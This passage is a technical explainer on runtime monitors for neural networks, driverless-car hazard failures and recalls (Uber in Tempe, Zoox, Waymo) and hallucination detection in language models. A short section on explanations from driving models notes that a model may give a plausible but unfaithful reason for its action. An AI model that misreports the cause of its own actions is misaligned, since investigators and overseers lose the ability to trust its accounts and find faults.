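2. For each class, collect the values of the neurons in a layer close to the output.
3. Record the lowest and the highest value of each neuron. With two neurons these limits form a rectangle. With $d$ neurons they form a $d$-dimensional box, which takes only $2d$ numbers to store.
4. In use, take the class that the network predicts for a new image and check whether the neuron values lie inside the box of that class. If even one neuron is out of range, reject the prediction.

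In an example with two neurons, five training inputs of the first class produce the values (0.02, 0.33), (0.04, 0.30), (0, 0.27), (0, 0.30) and (0, 0.39). The box for this class runs from 0 to 0.04 for the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 for the second. The box for the second class runs from 0.30 to 0.52 and from 0.45 to 0.51. An input with the values (0.20, 0.40) lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects it whatever the network predicts. If the values are (0.40, 0.50), the monitor accepts a prediction of the second class and rejects a prediction of the first.

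A single box can contain a lot of empty space. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example in which five points lie in two groups at opposite corners of their box. Two smaller boxes, one for each group, cover only an eighth of its area. Henzinger and colleagues therefore sort the values of each class into clusters and build one box per cluster. An engineer can also enlarge the boxes to get fewer false alarms, but the monitor then misses more of the inputs it should flag. On handwritten digits, with five classes in the training data and five new ones, enlarging the boxes by about 9% removed all the false alarms.

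The check takes less than a millisecond, and the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes. It can miss new objects, though, because it accepts anything whose values fall inside the right box. Wu and colleagues try to narrow this gap by also building boxes from the network's wrong decisions. If an input falls inside both kinds of box, their monitor marks it as uncertain. A developer who sees many such overlaps can tell that this layer does not separate good decisions from bad ones.

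### Scoring monitors by the network's errors

Guérin and colleagues, who coined the term out-of-model-scope, define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the right answer. A perfect monitor rejects everything outside this set and nothing inside it. As the brightened photographs of cats and frogs showed, unfamiliarity is only a rough proxy for this. A monitor that relies on it makes the system less available when it rejects correct answers and less safe when it accepts errors. Moreover, each network has its own scope, so a perfect monitor for one network may be wrong for another with the same training data.

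The usual OOD results are only a rough proxy for how well a monitor catches a network's errors, and somebody who relies on them could choose the wrong monitor. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on two types of network and 27 sets of unfamiliar images. The box monitor clearly caught the largest share of the networks' errors, but it did not stand out in the same way when they scored the monitors on detecting unfamiliar images. Testing monitors on errors takes little extra work, since researchers already have labelled test images and can check which ones the network gets wrong. Guérin and colleagues also want these tests to include unfamiliar images, which studies of error detection rarely use.

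Judging a monitor by the network errors it catches also changes how to build it. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training pictures. These 127 belong in the boxes if the monitor is meant to recognise unfamiliar pictures, because they are training data, but they make the boxes larger than they need to be if it is meant to catch errors. Leaving out such pictures raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision. The gain was small but consistent, and Dario and colleagues adopted the method for the runway detector.

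### What the monitors caught

The experiment uses LARD, a public data set of runway images from landing approaches. Its 12,212 training images are synthetic views from Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues kept only the 64% that lie inside the approach cone. They fine-tuned a small version of YOLOv5, a fast object detector, on 6,410 images of 22 runways and used five other runways for validation.

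The test set has 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, and some of the images are from outside the cone. An image counts as an error if the network misses the runway or draws a rectangle in the wrong place. The standard for placement is strict, because the overlap between the drawn rectangle and the true one must be at least 70% of the area the two cover together.

The results are given using three measures from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor rejects. Residual hazard is the share where the network is wrong and the monitor accepts. Availability cost is the share where the network is right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table is calculated from the other three by division.

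| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
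| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement one another. Together they catch 48% of the errors, and their joint safety gain is close to the sum of their separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the three monitors together reject 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would catch 41% of the errors. Among the images they accept, the network is still wrong 17.7% of the time, compared with 20.2% without monitoring. Adding the OOD monitor to the other two doesn't lower this rate.

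The ODD monitor shows most clearly that unfamiliar images and errors can be only loosely related. The network had never trained on images from outside the cone, yet it was wrong on 22% of the images this monitor rejected and 20% of those it accepted. The monitor is barely better than chance at detecting errors. This is a harsh way to judge it, though, because correct detections outside the cone count towards availability cost in the table. The safety case does not cover those detections, so a safety engineer would probably want the monitor to reject them.

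Only one of the three monitors, OMS, is clearly selective. It rejects 1.7 correct answers for every error it catches, compared with about 3.5 for each of the others, but it misses four out of five errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that these monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical systems.

### Blind spots shared with the network

A second test added brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and random noise to the same images, each at three strengths. The test left out the ODD monitor because the position data stayed the same, so the monitor could not react. Fog is outside the stated ODD, but a monitor without weather data cannot check for it.

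The OOD monitor rejected almost every noisy image. At the lowest noise strength this was excessive, because the network was still right on 68% of the images. Dario and colleagues find such caution acceptable for conditions that are rare in practice. The monitor did badly on medium-strength frosted-glass blur. The network was wrong on 38.6% of these images, and the monitor caught only 16% of the errors while rejecting 22% of the correct answers. The monitor checks only four simple properties of an image, and this blur apparently changed them very little.

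The OMS monitor's results on noise are more worrying. At the highest noise strength, the network was wrong on 81.6% of the images. The monitor rejected 6% of the wrong answers and 46% of the right ones, so the answers it accepted were more likely to be wrong than those it rejected. This is probably because it checks the internal values that belong to each rectangle the network draws. If the noise hides the runway completely and the network draws nothing, the monitor has no values to check.

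More generally, a learned monitor can share the blind spots of the network it watches. If the network has no feature that separates a runway from some kind of road, the internal values for both will fall into the same box, like those of the dogs and cats in the image classifier. The OOD monitor doesn't use the network's features, but it learns from the same training images, so anything missing or unusual in them affects it too. Both monitors in this experiment learned only from synthetic images, and Dario and colleagues left out LARD's real footage, so the test doesn't show how well either would work on images from a real camera.

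Monitors in older safety engineering avoid the problem by relying on something simple and separate. Ferreira and colleagues describe a factory robot that uses a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and compares it with its own braking distance. This works because the laser reading is directly relevant to the danger. But a laser cannot tell a pedestrian from a moving vehicle, and a car that braked hard for every object would be impractical. Vision tasks often have no simple substitute for the network, so engineers monitor one learned component with another. Dario and colleagues recommend running the OOD monitor before the OMS monitor, so that clearly corrupted images never reach the OMS monitor, which handles them worst.

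### After a rejection in flight

In the experiment a rejection has no further consequences, but a real aircraft would have to respond. It can break off the landing and climb away, or the system could hand over to the pilot or use another means of navigation, if there is one. Torens and colleagues include a demonstration of a landing at a vertiport (a landing site for aircraft that take off vertically) that was aborted because there were people, represented by puppets, on the ground.

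False alarms matter a great deal here because an approach produces a long series of images, and the three monitors together reject 39% of the correct detections. An aircraft that broke off at the first rejected image would hardly ever land. Waiting for several rejections in a row would reduce this problem, but successive images of the same runway look much alike, so mistaken rejections and missed errors could easily repeat from one image to the next. Dario and colleagues scored every image separately, so their results don't show how well any rule for a whole approach would work.

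### What the regulator asks for

The European aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance for machine learning systems that assist people or work with them. Dario and colleagues report that the guidance defines an ODD for each machine learning component, which can include limits on environment, place and time of day. The training data should represent this domain, and the guidance stresses the need for reliable OOD monitoring. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) sets out a process for putting the ODD definition into practice and applies it to a collision avoidance system. The resulting ODD was more detailed than earlier ones for the same task.

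Binding rules are still in preparation. EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026 EASA also extended its guidance to advanced automation, including operations where the human user is remote or absent and the system therefore cannot hand over to a pilot on board.

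### Monitors in the safety case

Hodge and colleagues describe where monitors fit into the safety case. Engineers first write down the ODD and the safety requirements of the whole system, then derive the requirements for each learned component. They collect data that cover these requirements, train the model, and give it to independent testers. These steps produce evidence about conditions that the engineers foresaw. A monitor is added at deployment because the environment will change and the safety case has to remain valid for as long as the system is in use. The monitor checks whether the design assumptions still hold, and the system logs every violation.

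The log is of little use unless someone has decided in advance how to act on it. Hodge and colleagues therefore ask for an update strategy alongside the monitor, which sets out the immediate reaction to an alert, how to assess its impact, and how to correct the cause. The correction depends on the cause. If a traffic sign detector, their example, fails on a sign that is rare in the training images, the developers need more data. If the images were adequate but the training settings kept the model from learning the sign, more data of the same kind may not help, and the developers have to change the training. If the sign is from outside the ODD, the question is whether the vehicle should be driving there at all.

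## Driverless cars that met floodwater, smoke and stopped school buses

A driverless car has to recognise hazards and respond within seconds, often with nobody on board who could take over. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) record the car's surroundings. Perception software finds objects in this data and classifies each one, for example as a vehicle, pedestrian or bicycle. Prediction software then estimates where each object will go next, and planning software chooses the car's path and speed.

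A driverless car can mishandle a hazard in three ways. Its sensors or perception software may miss the hazard. The software may detect the hazard but misidentify it, which usually makes the prediction wrong too. Or the software may recognise the hazard but plan the wrong response. Monitors like those on the runway detector could help with the first two failures but would do little about the third, which occurred in several robotaxis in 2025 and 2026.

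### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph, but the software kept changing its classification of her.

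| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
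| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

None of these predictions had her crossing the road. Software needs at least two positions to detect that an object is moving sideways, but Uber's software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the classification changed. After each change it had only one position for her and predicted that she would stay there. Even when a classification lasted long enough to build up a new history, the software generally expected vehicles and bicycles in a lane to travel along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and Uber's engineers had made no provision for people who do that.

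At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software placed her in the car's path and registered an emergency, but it did not brake. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s², about three-quarters of what the car could probably manage on that road, and avoiding the collision would have required harder braking. In any emergency, the software also delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard again or the operator in the driver's seat took over. It did not alert the operator until that second ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, when it also started to plan a gradual slowdown. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at the permitted maximum from 1.2 seconds before impact, with no delay while the brakes built up force, would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to about 17 mph.

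Uber told investigators that it had added the one-second delay because it was worried about false alarms, which can make a car brake or swerve violently for no reason. But the delay made the car depend on its operator when she had the least time to help. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had also fitted its own emergency braking, which could have served as a separate safeguard. This system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies.

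Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changed, to drop the one-second delay, and to brake even when braking could only soften the impact. It also kept Volvo's emergency braking active. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, when Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a revised version, the software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it. That result is encouraging, but Uber ran the simulation itself and already knew which case the software had to handle. Uber also reported that removing the delay did not increase false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

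### Smoke and closed freeways

The best records of the recent cases are the recall reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator for vehicle safety. The causes given in these reports are the companies' own findings. In a recall of a driverless fleet, the company that owns the cars usually updates their software or changes where they are allowed to drive, without sending them to a garage.

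Zoox, Amazon's self-driving car unit, recalled all 105 of its vehicles because the software may fail to detect and respond to heavy smoke, as the company wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). The recall followed an incident on 20 June 2026, when one of its empty robotaxis drove into a fire scene hidden by heavy smoke, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote employee guided it back out, and emergency workers then put traffic cones across two of the three lanes. There had been no cones before the car arrived, so the smoke was probably the earliest sign that the road was unsafe.

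Zoox described its remedy as an improvement to an "existing capability", which means the software already had some way of detecting smoke that did not work well enough here. The company found no similar event in its records, but other companies had related problems. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that a week before the recall, the top US vehicle safety official told the industry to deal with a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency workers.

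A car can also lose track of a hazard it has already detected. Zoox reported in an earlier filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025), that a stopped or very slow-moving car might, in rare cases, drive off without continuing to detect a person lying right beside it. The Tempe software kept detecting the woman but discarded her tracking history, so it too could act as though an object it had seen a moment earlier had never been there.

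The recall that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, decided on in June 2026 is harder to classify. It covers 3,871 vehicles and lists 13 events on freeways. Six cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs on two days in April and drove past them into construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing off a neighbouring lane and entered lanes under construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software in the Bay Area events may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

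The Phoenix cars therefore failed at recognition, although Waymo does not say whether the software missed the signs or misread them. Some of the Bay Area cars may have recognised the cones and driven between them anyway because the planner ranked something else as more dangerous. Better recognition alone would not fix that, so Waymo's update also gives construction zones a higher priority, as well as improving their recognition, and slows the car when it may already be inside one.

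### Floodwater and school buses

The flood recall is a clearer case of software recognising a hazard and responding badly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit, in San Antonio according to Transport Topics (2026). The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it described the defect as the car slowing but not stopping when it detects such water on faster roads.

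The software had flagged the water only as potentially impassable, and slowing down is a natural compromise when detection is uncertain. This is reasonable for a shallow puddle, because a car that stopped for every puddle on a fast road would itself be a hazard. But even a slow car can lose control in deep water, so the choice of reaction matters as much here as the score that triggers it.

With the school buses, recognising the hazard was itself part of what went wrong. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop arm, because children may be crossing. From September 2025 a number of Waymo cars stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo traced this to an interaction between two parts of its software, which it set out in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025):

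1. Waymo had long included a feature that keeps its cars from blocking "priority vehicles", a group that includes public buses and school buses.
2. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, a car that was waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The planner then moved the car forward to get out of the way.

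The blocking feature had caused no such behaviour before the release, and the new prediction method was probably an improvement in other situations. Testing either part alone might not have revealed the problem. Waymo reported 12 traffic citations and no collisions. On 17 November 2025, it finished installing an update that stops the software from prioritising traffic flow over waiting for a school bus.

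Waymo believed its cars now handled stopped school buses better than human drivers. But according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the school district in Austin, Texas, told NHTSA of five more incidents in November, after Waymo had announced the fix.

### The query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to investigate whether a completed recall had solved the problem. NHTSA said it did so because most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the date of the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

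NHTSA said that most of the incidents came after the update, but it said so in a query rather than a finding, and this is weaker evidence against the update than it sounds. Only eight weeks passed between the first event that Waymo knew of and the end of the update, compared with almost a year between the update and the query. Even if Waymo had cut the weekly number of incidents by three-quarters, and allowing for school holidays, most incidents could still have come after the update. The actual numbers would settle this, but *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny, points out that the total is hidden from the public. Waymo's figure doesn't settle it either, because a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The later incidents do show that the update did not remove every cause.

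An incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB report, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. The car sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

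The software abstained and handed the decision to a person, as engineers often recommend when a model is unsure. It had stopped the car in the right place, but the person's answer led the car to commit a violation. A stricter design might let a remote assistant keep a car stopped, but require further evidence before the assistant's answer can release it next to a school bus.

Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop. This doesn't excuse the Waymo car, but it shows why Waymo's safety board looked at how often people pass school buses when it decided on the recall. The verdict on a car can be very different depending on whether it is compared with perfect driving or human driving.

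### Restricting the cars or teaching them

When its cars miss or mishandle a hazard, a company can keep them away from it, which narrows the system's operational design domain. Alternatively, it can change the software so that the cars recognise the hazard and respond properly.

Restricting where the cars drive is much faster than developing a final remedy. On the day of the San Antonio event, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to limit driving on faster roads at risk of flooding. The remedy was still under development according to the filing of early May. A restriction is also easier to check than a trained model, since an engineer can read the rule. However, the rule only works if someone can predict where the hazard will be. In May, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*, online videos showed two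 Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm. The first restrictions had been too narrow, and Waymo then suspended its service in Dallas and five other cities.

Restricting where and when driverless cars operate works better for predictable hazards. Road agencies plan many construction zones in advance, and schools have fixed hours. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to, and whether it had an appropriate software fix. The January incident happened at 7:55 in the morning, so Waymo was still driving at such times in at least part of Austin. Nobody can schedule around fires, and a car may reach the smoke before the fire appears on any map. Zoox strengthened its measures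 for avoiding known fire scenes, but its cars still need to recognise smoke by themselves.

Updating the software keeps the service running and can work in places that no map covers, but it takes longer. Zoox released its update 25 days after the fire, and Waymo needed six weeks after the Bay Area events to update its fleet. More importantly, an update addresses only the causes that engineers have found, and the school bus record suggests how easily others remain. Waymo combined both remedies in the construction recall. It stopped freeway driving while it looked for the causes, then resumed it with new software and with operational changes for planned construction zones. That order seems right, provided that the company lifts a restriction because tests support it and not merely because the update is ready.

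### Scenes that are odd only in their meaning

Cones, a closed lane and workers are all familiar to a driving system, so a detector that looks for unfamiliar objects may raise no alarm when a car is about to drive between the cones. The danger comes from what the objects mean together. A stop sign's meaning also depends on context, and a car should not obey one that a worker is carrying across the road under one arm.

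Large language models may help because they were trained on a great deal of text about how such situations work. The perception software can list the objects in a scene and their positions, and a language model can assess whether the combination calls for caution. A vision-language model can process the camera image directly, which avoids the loss of detail in a list. Either model can output a flag along with a short reason, such as "the cones close this lane".

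These models still have to perceive the scene correctly, because a model that has not detected the cones cannot reason about them. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, chat models often missed common objects that had unusual forms or were in the background. Those tests measured only recognition, not how well a model judges the meaning of a scene.

Speed is another constraint. At 44 mph a car covers about 20 metres in a second, so a language model that takes several seconds to answer is too slow to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian. It could still help with a road closure further ahead. An engineer could run a fast check on every image, for instance by comparing its features with those of ordinary scenes, and call the language model only when the check raises a flag. The car would slow down while it waited for the answer. However, any hazard that the fast check passed as ordinary would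 never reach the language model.

Dangerous combinations are also rare, so most alarms would probably be false even with an accurate model. An alarm would therefore have to trigger a mild response, such as slowing down.

### Reasons from the car

A driving model can also generate explanations of its actions, as on-screen text or speech. A passenger might read that the car is waiting for children to cross. An explanation such as "moving forward to avoid blocking the bus" would have led engineers directly to the fault behind the school bus recall. Waymo found that fault in October 2025, several weeks after the first known event, by analysing why its cars were passing buses more often.

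Such a statement is useful for this purpose only if it gives the actual cause of the car's action. A model that has learned to imitate human commentary could produce a sensible reason for a manoeuvre that had another cause, and it is hard in general to make written reasons faithful. Older systems are easier to investigate. The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's software had separate steps for classification, prediction and planning, and recorded the output of each. No passenger could have used those records at the time, but investigators could see from them when the tracking history disappeared and when the braking delay began. A single network that goes directly from camera images to steering may have no such intermediate labels to record, and a written reason may be the only account that people can read. Investigators would then need to test that reason, for example by removing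 the stated cause from a recorded scene and checking whether the planned action changes.

### Recalls and crash rates

Recall reports describe failures but rarely give the number of times the cars handled the same hazard well. When NHTSA opened its first school bus investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it noted that Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week. At that pace, the 12 citations over seven weeks are roughly one per 1.2 million miles. That rate doesn't show how well the cars handle stopped school buses, because most miles have no school bus in sight. Waymo's filing does not give the number of stopped school buses the cars met in those weeks. Twelve failures would be 0.12% of 10,000 encounters, but 6% of 200.

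Crash rates take the amount of driving into account. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes Waymo as claiming twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, which would be a reduction of about 92%. If that is right, the benefit is large, and a few dozen illegal passes would not cancel it. But the claim comes from the company, and the comparison depends on whether the human drivers used similar roads at similar times and whether both groups reported their crashes equally fully. Raw counts are much less useful. The Dallas Observer reports that NHTSA's national figures for crashes involving automated driving fell from 118 in January 2026 to 31 in March, but without the number of miles driven, the drop could reflect less driving or slower reporting as easily as safer cars.

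Even a good crash comparison misses hazards that happened to hurt nobody. None of the school bus violations in Waymo's recall led to a collision, so a count of injury crashes would leave them out. According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and the fatal crash. Another vehicle hit the Uber car in 33 of them, and the Uber car hit something in only two. Those numbers did not show that the software had no provision for a person crossing away from a crosswalk.

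## A language model that does not know the answer

A false answer from a language model usually reads just like a true one. Researchers call such a plausible falsehood a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Someone who asks only once sees an exact date and has no reason to doubt it.

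### Many wordings, one meaning

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. It can be low even when the model is not guessing, because the model spreads its probability over wordings as well as facts. Suppose that, when asked for the capital of France, a model gives one third each to "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Each answer has a probability of only 33%, although all three name the same city. The entropy over the three wordings is ln 3, or 1.10, the same as for three different cities at one third each.

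The length of an answer also distorts the number. Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, so a long answer looks less certain than a short one that states the same fact. The usual correction is to average the logarithms of the token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues use this average in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), but admit that it has little theoretical justification.

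### Semantic entropy, step by step

Farquhar and colleagues measure the spread over meanings instead:

1. Put the same question to the model ten times, with enough randomness that its answers can differ. Also take one answer at a low randomness setting, as the model's best answer.
2. Group the ten answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, given the question. Another language model (GPT-3.5 in the main experiments) judges this. It compares each new answer with the first member of every existing group, and an answer that fits nowhere starts a new group.
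3. Estimate the probability $P(C_i)$ of each group. If the token probabilities are available, add up those of the answers in the group. Otherwise use the group's share of the ten answers, which works about as well.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i P(C_i)\,\ln P(C_i).$$

If the ten answers split into groups of 5, 3 and 2, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.347 + 0.361 + 0.322 = 1.03 nats (the unit for entropy calculated with natural logarithms). The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, even if their wording differs, and rises to 2.30 if they all disagree. The system can decline to answer, warn the user or run a search whenever the entropy exceeds a threshold.

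The grouping can go wrong. When asked for the launch date of BSkyB's digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact day. The method put these answers into separate groups and flagged a correct answer.

The original test covered five collections of questions (trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and school mathematics) and six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Farquhar and colleagues withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few mistakes with them. Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question collection, compared with 0.691 for entropy over wordings.

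Longer texts need more preparation, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Farquhar and colleagues had a model split each biography into single claims and write questions that each claim would answer. They then measured the entropy over three new answers plus the original claim. On 150 claims GPT-4 had written about 21 little-known people, this worked better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

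### Stated confidence and probes

Sampling takes a lot of compute. The system must generate ten extra answers, and grouping them takes 18 entailment judgements if they all agree and up to 90 if they all differ. Two other methods need much less compute.

A user can ask the model how confident it is. The simplest way is to have the model write a number next to its answer. Another is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of the token for "true". Farquhar and colleagues tested an elaborate form of this second method, in which the model also saw ten sampled answers and up to 20 solved examples, and measured an AUROC of 0.698. The method seemed to improve with model size, so it may have become more competitive since.

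A probe is a small classifier that takes the language model's internal activations as its input. An engineer collects questions with known answers, records the activations $h$ while the model responds, and fits weights $w$ and $b$ so that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w^\top h + b)}}$$

matches the results. After that, a check costs almost nothing, but the engineer needs access to the inside of the model, which companies that sell a model over the internet seldom give. The probe in the original test reached 0.687 and got worse when its training questions came from a different collection than the test questions.

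Semantic entropy has performed much worse in later comparisons. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 detectors on 17 collections of tasks, using four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the four models.

| Detector | Extra work per answer | Question answering | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | One short statement | 0.62–0.68 | 0.54–0.66 |
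| Probability of "false" when asked | One short question | 0.68–0.77 | 0.76–0.82 |
| Perplexity (average token probability) | Almost none | 0.67–0.76 | 0.63–0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | Five answers, then grouping | 0.59–0.66 | 0.51–0.62 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled answers | Almost none after training | 0.74–0.81 | 0.75–0.83 |
| SEP, a probe trained to predict semantic entropy | Almost none after training | 0.65–0.81 | 0.58–0.83 |

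Perplexity, which uses only token probabilities, beat semantic entropy on question answering for all four models. This test was harder for semantic entropy than the original because it used five samples instead of ten and included some multiple-choice questions, where wording hardly varies and grouping has little to correct. These differences can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics problems include a collection from the original study. In the new test, however, the models had to write out their working, and two correct solutions with different steps may not entail each other.

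The probes' lead is probably somewhat overstated. OpenHalDet split each collection into training and test questions, so a probe's training questions could closely resemble its test questions, and the original study had shown how much that matters. The choice of probe also matters, since some other detectors that use internal activations did worse than perplexity.

*BEACON* (2026) combines semantic entropy with 30 other signals, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is rephrased. The combination reached an AUROC of 0.825 in its best run, compared with 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Both figures come from BEACON's own benchmark, so an independent test might find a smaller gap.

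### An error repeated in every sample

If a model has learned a common misconception, all ten answers may repeat it. The entropy is then 0, which indicates maximum certainty even though the answer is false. Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not cover this case. They designed it to detect confabulations, their term for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could easily produce a different answer.

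Taking more samples does not help semantic entropy detect a false answer that the model strongly favors. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) expresses semantic entropy as a function of only the model's own distribution over answers. A hundred samples measure that distribution more precisely than ten, but if the model puts 98% of its probability on a false answer, the extra samples only give a better estimate of that percentage.

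Even when the samples vary, entropy measures how much they disagree, not whether they are wrong. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although the correct answer is 1. Two groups of answers have an entropy of at most 0.69, so these ten wrong answers would look safer than the 5-3-2 split above, in which half of the answers might be right.

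An experiment in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough estimate of how common repeated errors are. Four leading models each answered the 4,326 short factual questions of a test called SimpleQA twice, then judged whether their two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. For Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4, about a third of the wrong answers passed this check. For Claude Opus 4.5, about two thirds did, possibly because it had already declined many of the questions on which its answers would have varied. Ten samples would catch more errors than two samples would, so these shares are upper estimates for the full method. They are still large enough that a user should not treat agreement between samples as confirmation.

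A probe whose training labels come from outside the model can in principle do better. If its training questions include misconceptions, it may find some trace of them in the model's internal states. SEP lacks this advantage because it learns to predict semantic entropy, so it misses the same errors that semantic entropy misses.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues trace hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. They show that this produces errors even if every sentence in the text is true. Any language model also yields a classifier for "is this statement valid?", which accepts a statement if the model's probability for it is above a set level. Now test this classifier on a mixture, half of it valid statements and half random errors. If $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is false,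 and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the classifier's error rate, then

$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and $\delta$ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small.

For example, no pattern connects a person's name with their birthday, so the classifier can only guess for people who are missing from the training text. Each of them has 364 wrong dates and one right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is small and the bound is close to one. A related result is that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely make mistakes about the capitals of countries, which appear many times in the training text.

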